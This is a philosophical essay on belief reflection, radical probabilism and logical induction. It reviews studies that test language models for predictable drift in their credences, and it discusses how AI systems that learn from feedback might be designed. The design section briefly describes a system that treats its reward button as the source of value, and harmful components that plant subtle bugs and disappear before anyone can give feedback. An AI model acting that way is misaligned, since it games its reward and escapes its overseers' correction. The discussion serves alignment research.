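For Persi, D is 0.05. For the drug it is 0.989, which leaves the credence in flying at 0.001.

The restriction still has consequences that some people resist. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. Most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower their credence now, rather than stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, provided they expect that evidence to be true and not misleading. That seems correct, since the record of failed discoveries is already evidence about this one.

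Briggs's formula is less useful to someone who is about to think through a problem. To calculate D, they need a list of everything they might learn and a present credence in X given each item. Given such a list, the formula follows from the probability laws alone, as Briggs acknowledges. A mathematician starting a year's work on P versus NP has no such list, and wants to know whether to trust future credences that won't come from conditioning.

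Briggs also argues that the bets against people who violate reflection reveal only "self-doubt". These people suspect, perhaps correctly, that they will fail to condition. To test for incoherence, Briggs holds someone's bets fixed and checks whether that person would lose even in possible situations where their credences were different. Someone who breaks the probability laws would still lose, but someone who violates reflection might not. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that the test sets the bar for coherence too high, wrongly classifying some self-doubt as incoherence.

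Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, gets a similar result without the test by treating the bets only as a diagnosis. The bets against the person about to take LSQ correctly show that something is wrong with how their beliefs will change, but they don't imply that the person should start believing they can fly to make the two credences match. Forgetting is also a defect on this view, but a small one that may not be worth the effort of preventing.

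### Which changes count as learning

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms treats reflection as the mark of an episode that a person regards as a legitimate way to acquire information, so a violation indicates that the person doesn't see the episode that way. On this view, Christensen's and Talbott's cases aren't counterexamples to a principle about learning, because the people in them don't expect to learn anything.

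Whether a person should trust a future belief can depend on how they think they will come to hold it. In one of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at the fictional William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. The agnostic expects that studying there would raise their credence in God to 0.9. If they think the university would ruin their standards of evidence, the prospect of reaching 0.9 should not change their current credence. If they think it would teach them to notice evidence that they now miss, their current credence in God, conditional on reaching 0.9, should be 0.9.

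But this defense looks circular. If "learning" just means a change for which reflection holds, then every counterexample is excluded by definition. Skyrms needs an independent account of learning. The most promising one uses a theorem about decisions, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and Frank Ramsey had sketched in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

### What thinking first is worth

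Suppose you can take or decline a bet that pays $1 if X is true and loses $1 if X is false. Your credence in X is 0.5, so the bet's expected value is zero. If you think for an hour first, your credence will move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. You will decline the bet at 0.2 and take it at 0.8, when its expected value will be $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. Thinking first is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.60 = $0.30 on average.

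Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who conditions on it. Skyrms extended the result to black-box learning. His argument uses reflection twice:

1. At a credence of p, your best option is worth 2p − 1 dollars if p is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The graph of this value is flat up to 0.5 and then rises. In general, the value of the best of several options is the upper edge of several straight lines, so it can bend upward but never downward. The average height of such a graph at several points is at least its height at the average point. Reflection implies that your possible later credences average to your present one, so the average value of deciding later is at least the value of deciding now.
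2. The 60 cents is the bet's value by your later credence. Reflection makes your present self agree with it, because your present credence in X, given that you will end at 0.8, is also 0.8.

None of these steps depends on what happens during the hour, so you don't need a list of possible observations or a partition on which Jeffrey's rule applies. Skyrms includes the case in which you are "just going to think about some subject matter".

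The theorem assumes that thinking is free and leaves your options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check, so it can't be used when it is needed. The theorem also assumes that you expect to choose well by your later credences, unlike a compulsive loser who reasons correctly and then picks the worst option.

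More awkwardly, the theorem fails in the decision theory that Jeffrey himself proposed in 1965, which values an act by what is likely given that you perform it. Suppose a predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may also take an open box containing $1,000. On Jeffrey's theory, taking only the closed box is worth $900,000. If you could look inside first, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. Looking first is worth only $101,000, so you would refuse a free look. Skyrms's argument relies instead on Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which your choice isn't evidence about what is in the box.

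### When the hour of thought misleads

Now suppose you still expect to end at 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, but don't fully trust the result. You will take the bet only if you end at 0.8, so the value of thinking first depends on your present credence in X given that you will end at 0.8.

| Present credence in X, given a later credence of 0.8 | Value of thinking first |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | +30 cents |
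| 0.6 | +10 cents |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −30 cents |

The last row describes someone like Skyrms's prisoner, who expects a villain to implant a "mindworm" that will make them update on the opposite of what an experiment shows. By their present credences, they would do better to decide now.

In the second row, reflection fails. Thinking still helps with this bet, but it would hurt with others. Suppose you could buy a $1 ticket on X for 70 cents. If your credence in X ended at 0.8, you would buy the ticket, but by your present credences it would be worth only 60 cents in that case, a loss of 10 cents. You have an even chance of ending at 0.8, so thinking first costs you 5 cents on average.

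For any violation of reflection, there is a harmful decision you could be led to make, as long as you will know your own later credence. Suppose your credence in X, given that your later credence in X will be a, is b. You will later be offered a ticket on X at a price halfway between a and b, with a refund unless your later credence is a. If b is below a, you will buy a ticket that you now consider overpriced. If b is above a, you will turn down a ticket that you now consider a bargain. In both cases you would expect to do better by deciding now.

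Huttegger uses this connection in *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) to propose that learning can at least partly be characterized as a change in belief that doesn't foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. If there are finitely many possibilities, a martingale condition follows. The later self has to know its own credences, unlike the modest expert in "Deference Done Better", who was worth deferring to but violated reflection.

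*In Defense of Reflection* contains another argument, based on accuracy. Suppose your present credence in a claim, conditional on your later credence being 0.8, is 0.6. Under that condition, the expected squared penalty is 0.28 for a later credence of 0.8 and 0.24 for 0.6, so you now expect to be more accurate if you end at 0.6 whenever you would have ended at 0.8. Huttegger shows that no such improvement is available if and only if reflection holds, and that this result doesn't depend on using squared distance.

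So Skyrms's reply isn't circular. We can define a learning episode in terms of decisions or accuracy, and reflection follows. But both arguments rely on expected values calculated with the person's present credences. Someone convinced that LSQ reveals a hidden talent for flight could satisfy reflection, and would calculate that they should take the drug before deciding whether to jump off a roof. The theorem identifies what a person should regard as learning given what they already believe, so it can't correct them if they trust the wrong things.

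### Continued thought and psychedelic pills

In Demski's answer to the drug case, a radical probabilist has some idea of a virtuous epistemic process, meaning a good way of forming beliefs. They trust what that process will produce, not whatever they will believe next. Suppose a person's credences so far are P₁, P₂, ..., Pₙ. With another day's thought they would reach Pₙ₊₁, which they trust. A psychedelic pill that rewrote their beliefs would give them some other credences Q, which they have no reason to trust.

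In effect, this applies reflection to the credence that careful thought would produce, rather than the credence the person will actually have. Someone about to take LSQ can have a credence of 0.99 that they can fly, given that careful thought would lead them to 0.99, but a credence of 0.001, given only that they will be 99% sure. Demski's restriction doesn't require the later credences to come from conditioning, whereas Briggs's does, so Demski's can cover a year spent on P versus NP.

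A reader asked Demski how this follows from the axioms of radical probabilism, and whether someone could have an idea of virtue so loose that they trusted anything they came to believe. Demski conceded that it doesn't follow, but called it the sensible interpretation of the axioms and said it needed more development. The axioms therefore allow a person to trust the pill, and calling that person unreasonable requires a standard for good thinking that radical probabilism doesn't supply.

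People also can't say exactly which process they trust. They expect to reach better conclusions by doing philosophy, but they can't precisely describe what counts as continuing to do it and what counts as a disruption. Another reader asked how to separate corrupting influences from good ones, given that people learn by talking, reading and observing. A sound argument and Persi's patter both come from outside a person and change their mind.

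A logical inductor has a clearer boundary. Its outside information comes from the deductive process, which it treats as a source of truth, and a mathematical definition determines its prices from that information. It trusts the later prices given by this definition, with exceptions for some self-referential sentences. That trust need not extend to what the computer running it outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation.

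### Trusting another reasoner

A person can also trust someone else's process. Write P for one reasoner's credences and Q for another's. P trusts Q about X, when both have thought for n days, if

P_n(X | Q_n(X) = a) = a.

P might trust Q even more than this, and defer to Q's opinion after n days of thinking, however long P had thought. But radical probabilism doesn't require P to trust Q at all, even if both are perfectly rational by its standards.

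Demski concludes that one can't always rationally switch from one good process to another. The sequences P₁, P₂, P₃, ... and Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, ... may both be rational while P₁, P₂, P₃, Q₄, Q₅, ... is not, because P₃ may not trust Q₄. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule out this switch. If Q is a logical inductor, so is the spliced sequence, because it differs from Q only on the first three days, so the objection has to come from P's credences on the third day.

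Reasoners who start with different beliefs can come to make similar predictions after seeing the same feedback. Suppose two people are predicting tosses of a biased coin. One uses Laplace's rule, which starts at 0.5, and the other estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 9)/(tosses + 10), which starts at 0.9. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, their estimates are 0.700 and 0.702. Each then has good reason to take the other's next prediction seriously.

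Something similar should happen with logical inductors on the kinds of questions that proofs or observations regularly settle. Suppose the second inductor's prices are reliably better than the first's, and a trader in the first market can look them up quickly enough. The trader can repeatedly buy what the first inductor underprices and collect the payout when the question is settled. To avoid exploitation, the first inductor must eventually take the second's prices into account. In the discussion of Demski's essay, the claim that two logical inductors eventually have reason to trust each other on such questions rests on an unpublished theorem. Readers therefore cannot check the theorem's exact conditions, such as how quickly the feedback must arrive.

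No such pressure exists for undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable from the usual axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent. Suppose one inductor's price for it settles near 30 cents and another's near 70 cents. A trader in the first market who knows the second price can buy at 30 cents, but can only sell at about the same price, and no proof will make the ticket pay. Trading therefore doesn't push the first inductor's price toward 70 cents, even if the second inductor has been computing for a million days longer.

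## Testing whether language models' beliefs drift predictably as they reason

Researchers can check whether a language model's credences tend to drift as it reasons. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. On hundreds of questions, researchers ask the model for a probability, let it write out its reasoning, and ask again. Nobody can do the same for a mathematician working on P versus NP, because the mathematician can live through a given year of that work only once.

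Under conservation of expected evidence, today's credence equals today's expectation of any later credence, so a model's first probability should not predict whether its second will be higher or lower. Suppose that answers starting at 0.7 end at 0.8 on average, and answers starting at 0.3 end at 0.2. Reasoning then predictably strengthens the model's initial view, and someone who had seen only the first answer could bet profitably on the second.

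He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this drift by fitting a straight line to many pairs of answers:

change in probability = M × first probability + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. In the example, the change goes from −0.1 to +0.1 as the first probability goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so M is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive score indicates entrenchment, while a negative score means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The score does not include the constant, so it does not detect drift that is the same at every starting probability. If every probability rose by 0.1, M would be zero even though the direction of change was predictable.

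### Thinking without new data

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models considered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, debatable opinions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, without receiving any outside information. They did this with no special instruction, with an instruction to question their first opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for it.

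Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 in forecasting, about 0.10 on opinions and 0.057 on paper reviews. The published average for paper reviews is 0.086, which requires counting the three negative scores as positive. All three came from models told to argue for their first opinion, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment.

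Each score measures drift in a single step of reasoning, so the drift can build up over several steps. If the line crosses zero at 0.5, a score of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.7 to 0.72 in one step and to about 0.82 in five. Debate did better in forecasting, where none of the 18 scores was statistically distinguishable from zero. Telling a model to question its first opinion made little difference.

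In forecasting, the setups with larger scores were less accurate. A score near zero went with an average squared penalty just under 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. A score of 0.04 went with a worse penalty. But in the same data, reasoning tended slightly to move answers toward the truth, so it can help on average even when it moves them in a predictable direction.

All six models date from before mid-2025. DeepSeek R1, which its developer trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was the most resistant, but all nine of its step-by-step scores were still positive. He and colleagues did not study that kind of training systematically, so their averages are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

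Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used martingales to test language models slightly earlier, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They studied how models adapt to examples in their prompts. Given the same examples, a model's prediction for the next item in a sequence should match its prediction for an item much further on. The models violated this condition on artificial data, such as simulated coin tosses, and the researchers concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian in general.

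Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, and took the probability of each option directly from the model's calculations. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift. Settled averages are necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, since upward drift in some runs could cancel downward drift in others. The measured probabilities are also for what the model will write next, which may differ from its credence that an option is correct.

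Some martingales in language models provide no information about the models' beliefs. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* that the running total of gaps between the words a model produces and the probabilities it gave them is a martingale. This holds for every model, however poor its predictions, because the program draws each word from those same probabilities.

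### Adding new evidence

When new data arrive between answers, a violation can come from misjudging the data as well as from the reasoning. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments over ten rounds. After each round, the models saw results from published datasets. GPT-5-mini read their reasoning and estimated how likely those models thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination.

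Here the scores were negative. The models overreacted to the results, and their probabilities moved about three times as far after the first round as in later ones. Replacing the chemicals' names with generic labels, or removing the chemistry altogether, left the pattern in place.

Akke and colleagues confirmed this with a second test, which the economists Augenblick and Rabin published in 2021. It compares the sum of the squared changes in a credence p with the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). For a martingale, the two are equal on average. If a credence goes from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, the squared change is 0.09, and p(1 − p) also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back, the squared changes add up to 0.18, but uncertainty has not fallen. The models' probabilities moved too much by this measure as well.

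*DERELAB* (2026) found the opposite fault on a different task, reasoning with rules that have exceptions. When new information conflicted with a model's earlier conclusion, most models favored the earlier conclusion. This bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, which fits poorly with the idea that thinking always entrenches a model's earlier conclusions, although here the model was thinking about new information. The two studies suggest that models give too much weight to noisy measurements and too little to stated exceptions, so no single correction would fix both faults.

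Other studies compare models with correct Bayesian updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, models cannot reliably compute even simple updates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models working on software problems re-estimated their chance of success after each use of a tool. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of non-reasoning models.

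Models can also respond differently when the same examples appear in a different order. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace this to the component that records each word's position. They find that the predictions are nevertheless closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the examples, most clearly when there are few examples. This weakens Falck, Wang and Holmes's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a predictor can be close to the Bayesian answer and still violate the martingale condition.

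### Stated probabilities and credences

The probabilities in He and colleagues' regression came from GPT-4o rather than from the models being tested. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assigned a probability at each step, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The score therefore describes how the reasoning would shift the beliefs of a reader like GPT-4o. Probabilities from other judges, including two people, had correlations with GPT-4o's of between 0.72 and 0.88.

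That agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. The judges received the whole chain of reasoning at once, so its ending could have influenced their estimates of the early credences. Suppose a credence starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to end at 0.8 or 0.2. A judge influenced by the ending might put the start at 0.53 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The early estimates would then predict the direction of the change every time, and a faultless reasoner would look entrenched.

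Random errors have the opposite effect. If a judge's first number is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction. Akke and colleagues show that for a perfect Bayesian the expected score is

M = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the credences + variance of the errors).

If the credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.05, M is about −0.06. A measured score of 0.037 would then correspond to a true slope of about 0.10, so random error would make He and colleagues' results too small. Akke and colleagues correct for the errors by replacing the current reading with the one from the previous step. In a simulation, this changed a perfect Bayesian's score from −0.035 to 0.002. Akke and colleagues still find overreaction after the correction.

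The correction doesn't help with a systematic gap between reports and credences. Suppose a model's credence is 0.75 and will move to 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, as conservation allows. The table shows what an experimenter would see if the model's first report were too cautious or too confident.

| | Accurate report | Cautious report | Overconfident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
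| Average after reasoning | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Apparent drift | 0 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

Caution about the first answer therefore looks like entrenchment, while overconfidence about it looks like overreaction. Akke and colleagues found that their judge's numbers were overconfident, but could not determine how much of the overconfidence came from the judge and how much from the models.

Two studies test whether the probability a model states directly is a good guide to its behavior. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability of disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used to decide, knowing the decision too would not improve a prediction of who was ill. It did improve the prediction, though only slightly for the strongest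 models.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each from medicine, a social deduction game and social science. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. That figure depends on ranking cases correctly, which a model could do while understating every probability. But the strongest model also switched decisions close to the probabilities its instructions specified, so its stated probabilities had roughly the right scale. Such models' stated probabilities seem good enough to make a martingale test worthwhile.

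They still leave out some information a model could use. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem. Confidence was better calibrated afterward, but a separate predictor given the model's internal state from before it answered recovered much of the improvement. A trader with access to that state could often foresee how the stated confidence would change, even if the first stated confidence didn't help predict the change.

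### Arbitrage between forecasts

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a trader could gain from it. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and, when asked separately, gives its negation 0.5. At those odds, the model would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A trader who sells the model both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, making 10 cents.

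Their measure replaces these bets with a logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The trader gets the largest guaranteed gain by changing the two forecasts to about 0.55 and 0.45. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, then uses these numbers as its forecasts.

One round of correction does not guarantee that the program is consistent. When asked about a claim's negation, the program checks its answer against the negation of that negation, and a language model may answer "it is false that the claim is false" differently from the claim itself. Paleka and colleagues therefore also study repeated corrections and prove a consistency theorem for them. One of the simplest traders in logical induction exploits the same kind of mismatch between a sentence and its double negation.

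An arbitrage check can show a fault from one pair of answers, while a martingale test has to average over questions. But the result can depend on how the experimenter asks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models' probabilities from separate conversations often violate the probability laws, while stronger models are mostly consistent within one conversation. A model could also pass every check on its simultaneous answers and still drift whenever it reasons.

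### The model's expectation and the experimenter's average

Conservation concerns the expectation a reasoner calculates with its own credences. A martingale test uses the average result on questions an experimenter chose, and that average can differ from the reasoner's expectation even if the reasoner updates perfectly.

In Demski's fair coin example, an observer is sure that the coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and has credence 2/3 in the second hypothesis. A head will raise this credence to 0.8 and a tail will lower it to 0.5. The observer gives heads a probability of 5/9, so their expected credence after the toss is still 2/3. But because the coin is fair, their credence after the toss will average 0.65. If it starts at 1/3 instead, it will average 0.35. From these two cases, an experimenter would calculate a Martingale Score of −0.1 and diagnose overreaction, even though the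 observer conditions correctly and is wrong only about the coin. The models that Akke and colleagues tested may have made a similar mistake by assuming that the measurements were more reliable than they were.

A positive score can be equally misleading. Suppose a model initially assigns probability 0.7 to true arithmetic claims and 0.3 to false ones, then works them out and ends at 1 and 0. Its score is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, far above anything He and colleagues found, but its reasoning has no flaw. For a reasoner that always reaches the truth, the score only measures whether the first answers were well calibrated. The score also depends on the choice of questions. If the experimenter had picked claims that look true but are false, the same model's answers would have moved the other way.

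A model's reasoning also varies between attempts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the chains of reasoning. Averaging over many chains for one question would remove the effect of the experimenter's mix of questions, but it would give the average the model actually reaches rather than the average it expects to reach.

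Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (*Me, Myself, and π*, 2026) come closest to measuring a model's own expectation. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded how often it chose each option after reasoning. They also asked it, without letting it reason, to choose immediately and to predict what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate choices were.

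These were choices, and expecting to choose differently after thinking is not in itself inconsistent. If they had been credences in a factual claim, the gap would have violated conservation directly, because the model's expected later credence would have differed from its present one. A bookie could then have made the same trades that caught the editor who expected to lose confidence over the weekend. Asking a model the same questions about factual claims would test conservation itself.

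Under logical induction, some patterns count as faults even if the reasoner doesn't expect them, which narrows the gap between the two averages. Suppose an efficient program could list sentences on which a logical inductor's prices above 50 cents kept rising and those below kept falling, by some minimum average amount. A trader could exploit this by buying the sentences priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below, so the pattern must fade.

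The logical induction criterion sets no deadline for a reasoner's beliefs to stop drifting predictably, so no finite set of test questions can show that a reasoner violates it. It also doesn't cover questions that an experimenter picks after seeing how the answers moved. Unlike a logical inductor, a language model that is no longer being trained carries nothing from one question to the next unless someone puts its past results in the prompt. A trader who has found a pattern in its answers can therefore keep profiting from that pattern until the developer trains the model again.

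## Designing AI systems that revise beliefs by reasoning

Retraining changes a model's answers from outside, but a system built on radical probabilism would also revise its own beliefs as it reasoned. Its designer would first have to decide what counts as an input. *Radical Probabilism*, the 2020 essay that grew out of Demski's talk, includes a dialogue between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic probabilist" who vows never to design an AI with uncertain observations. Demski continued the dialogue in the essay's online discussion.

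### Where observations enter

The dogmatic probabilist appeals to good engineering. A camera may be unreliable, but once its bits reach the main program, the program can assign probability 1 to having received them and infer what was probably in front of the lens. The hardware should handle faults inside the main program. For example, three processors could run every calculation and go with the majority. If each errs independently 1% of the time, the majority fails in at most about 0.03% of cases. The program then never has to reason about its own circuits, which would be intractable.

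This design depends on choosing the observation carefully. Schwarz points out that treating evidence E as certain presupposes a system that always updates on E if E is true and never does if E is false. Engineers can come close to building such a system when E is "these bits arrived", but not when E is "there is a box on the table".

In the dialogue, the character Jeffrey replies that error-checking is part of rational thought. A system could attach a credence to each result and repeat a calculation only when more confidence is worth the time. He grants that every machine has some place where signals become evidence. He objects only to designing the AI so that evidence can directly affect only a special class of "sensory" propositions.

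Logical uncertainty makes such a class hard to define. Suppose a system has credence 0.01 that a certain large odd number is prime. A standard randomized test always passes primes and passes other odd numbers at most a quarter of the time. Three passes raise the credence to at least 0.39, and ten raise it to about 0.9999. The test result looks like an observation if the test runs on a separate chip, but like a step of reasoning if the main program runs it. In either case, the initial credence of 0.01 violates the probability laws, as do the ten-cent prices on the digits of pi.

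One of Demski's readers argued that a richer model would be enough. The system could condition on "my inference algorithm received a message about E" and model everything that might have corrupted the message. This seems right for perception, since it adds only a step or two to the calculation. Demski answered that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true world to be among the hypotheses, and a system can't contain a complete model of a world that contains the system. The reader found this convincing. The dogmatic probabilist still hopes for a fully Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty but admits that he can't provide one.

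### Feedback on how to think

If evidence can bear on any proposition, a teacher can supply virtual evidence about abstract matters, including how to reason. Suppose a system forecasts an election by two methods. Recent polls give a candidate an 80% chance, and the historical record gives 30%. The system has credence 0.4 that the historical method is the better guide, so its forecast is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60.

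A teacher who thinks the system relies too much on polls enters a likelihood ratio of 3:1 in favor of the historical method. The system's credence in that method rises to 2/3, and its forecast falls to about 0.47, although it has learned nothing new about the election.

A conventional Bayesian system could get the same result by observing the teacher's remark and judging it three times as likely if the historical method is better than if it isn't. This takes more work, but it lets the system learn how far to trust the teacher. A neighbor who is "99% sure" that your alarm went off shouldn't multiply your odds by 99 if the neighbor is usually overconfident. Conditioning on the remark is therefore better when the system has a good model of the teacher. Virtual evidence is most useful when the system has no such model, which is likely for remarks about methods of reasoning.

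Solomonoff induction has no natural place for this kind of feedback. According to *Radical Probabilism*, standard sequence prediction assumes that each observation reveals one symbol from a fixed list, that the symbols arrive in a fixed order, and that only accuracy at the moment of arrival matters. A teacher's comment on a method can come at any time and need not be about any particular symbol. It may also be meant to improve beliefs about things the system will never observe.

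In Demski's example, a theorem prover reveals the nth symbol of a sequence when it proves or refutes the nth sentence of arithmetic. The symbol is 1 if the sentence is proved and 0 if it is refuted. Solomonoff induction predicts this sequence poorly because no program can settle every sentence consistently, so it gives probability zero to the sequences that agree with the axioms. A copy of the prover running one step faster would predict each symbol correctly just before it appeared, but it would give no useful credences earlier, when someone planning ahead needs them.

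A designer could add the teacher's remarks to the data as extra symbols. The system would then learn to predict the remarks, and would follow them only where doing so helped it predict later symbols. That might work well for election forecasts, but it wouldn't help with questions whose answers never appear in the data.

### Learning what counts as correct

Demski developed the idea of feedback on reasoning later in 2020, in his research agenda "Learning Normativity". He uses "normativity" to mean correct behavior, in the loose sense of "should". Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, notes that learning normativity differs from both learning people's values and imitating people.

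A system that only imitated human text would learn to reproduce its typos. Children also encounter plenty of mistakes in the language they hear, but they learn to tell mistakes from correct usage. Native speakers recognize good grammar more reliably than they produce it, and can't state all its rules. No rulebook, collection of texts or individual speaker's judgment defines correct usage exactly, though each provides evidence about it.

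The follow-up post *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* connects this to a familiar problem in AI alignment. No one has a perfect formula for scoring an AI's behavior, and strong optimization amplifies the errors in an imperfect one. Demski wants a system that treats all feedback as uncertain, can later reinterpret it, and accepts criticism of its reasoning as well as its answers.

A teacher needs a way to reject a bad model directly when that model makes good predictions. For example, a system that learns from a reward button may predict its rewards best by treating the button itself as the source of value. Giving more rewards for good actions can't correct that model, because it predicts those rewards accurately.

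Rejecting one hypothesis at a time teaches a Bayesian system little. Suppose two hypotheses are programs that begin with the same flawed code and have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, while an unrelated program has a weight of 0.4. If the teacher deletes the first program, the weight of the remaining flawed program rises from 0.2 to 1/3, and that of the unrelated program rises from 0.4 to 2/3. Virtual evidence of 9:1 against the shared code would instead cut the flawed pair's combined weight from 0.6 to about 0.14, but the system must already be able to represent what the two programs have in common.

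The part of the system that judges hypotheses could also be flawed, so it needs feedback, and so does whatever judges that part. Demski tried to use quantilizers to combine all these levels into a single learner. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few percent of a set of presumably safe options instead of always taking the best one. Other quantilizers would choose each quantilizer's scoring rule and set of options, and so on without end.

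He found two serious faults in his own design. First, the rule for turning feedback into changes stays fixed, so a system that learned to interpret people better would still process their corrections in the old way. Plain virtual evidence has the same fault, since the ratio is fixed once the teacher enters it. Second, harmful elements at the top level could plant subtle bugs in the levels below and disappear before anyone could give feedback on them.

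Another reader doubted that people can give good feedback at such abstract levels, where they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The reader also suggested that a system that understands reasonably well what it means to be helpful might not need to learn at every level. The doubt about feedback applies equally to the teacher who supplied the 3:1 ratio, since a teacher could be confident in a ratio about a method and still be wrong across thousands of forecasts.

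### Letting the parts reason freely

Demski's parable *The Bayesian Tyrant* (2020) concerns a different design decision, whether every component of a system must follow Bayes' rule. A king sets up a betting market to advise him. A man called the Fool profits by correcting the market's poor calibration, which annoys the king, so he orders all traders to register their probabilities in advance and change them only by conditioning. Most traders leave. The Fool stays and keeps winning by registering a model that conditions on odds compiled by the departed traders and posted on a tree.

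The lesson for design is to judge components by their results. A system could treat its components as hypotheses and weight them by Bayes' rule, while letting each one revise its own predictions through further reasoning. Suppose two components start with equal weight. One reasons longer and gives true claims a probability of 0.9, while the other gives them 0.6. After ten such claims, the first has about 98% of the weight, even though it may never have conditioned on anything.

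This is only one step toward logical induction. The outer layer still conditions, so its beliefs can swing forever between two equally wrong components, as those of the observer of Demski's fair coin did. The reader who favored richer models suggested adding new models to the pool over time, as logical induction adds traders. That could fix many failures caused by missing hypotheses, but the reader conceded that it was unclear how it would work for logical uncertainty.

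### Values without a utility function

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski extends the freedom to revise beliefs to include revising values. He argues that a rational agent need not have a computable function that assigns a number to every possible physical state of the universe. In Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent values propositions directly, so it can value a friend's recovery without first valuing every arrangement of particles in which the friend recovers. If A and B are incompatible, the value of "A or B" must be the average of their values, weighted by the agent's credences in them.

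His example is an agent that gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. No program can always compute the score from the agent's daily record, because either score is still possible after a million days without a press. But it can be easy to keep an expected score up to date. Suppose the agent starts with credence 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, leaving 1/2 for never. Its expected score is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

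In the version based on logical induction, these expectations need not come from an underlying utility function. The agent estimates how good each option is and revises that estimate by reasoning, as it revises its credence in a conjecture. Its values then depend on its trust in the reasoning that will refine them.

In a critical review posted with the essay, the reviewer agrees that defining values over physical states causes trouble when an agent's physics changes. But the reviewer says Demski has not shown how the agent would form propositions or update their values, or proved that it would behave well. The reviewer suggests another solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expectations. The reviewer also notes that under some computable probabilities for the daily record, the chance of ever pressing the button is uncomputable. The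 criticism is fair, because Demski shows that an agent could do without a utility function but does not provide a design for such an agent.

Demski himself also warns that if delay brings some benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while remaining confident that it would eventually press it. No finite record refutes that belief, and if the axioms don't refute it either, no trader ever collects on a bet against it.

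### When someone alters the reasoning

An agent whose values depend on future thought should satisfy conservation of expected evidence for its values too. This requirement applies to changes from reflection that the agent trusts, not to every change that training or tampering might cause.

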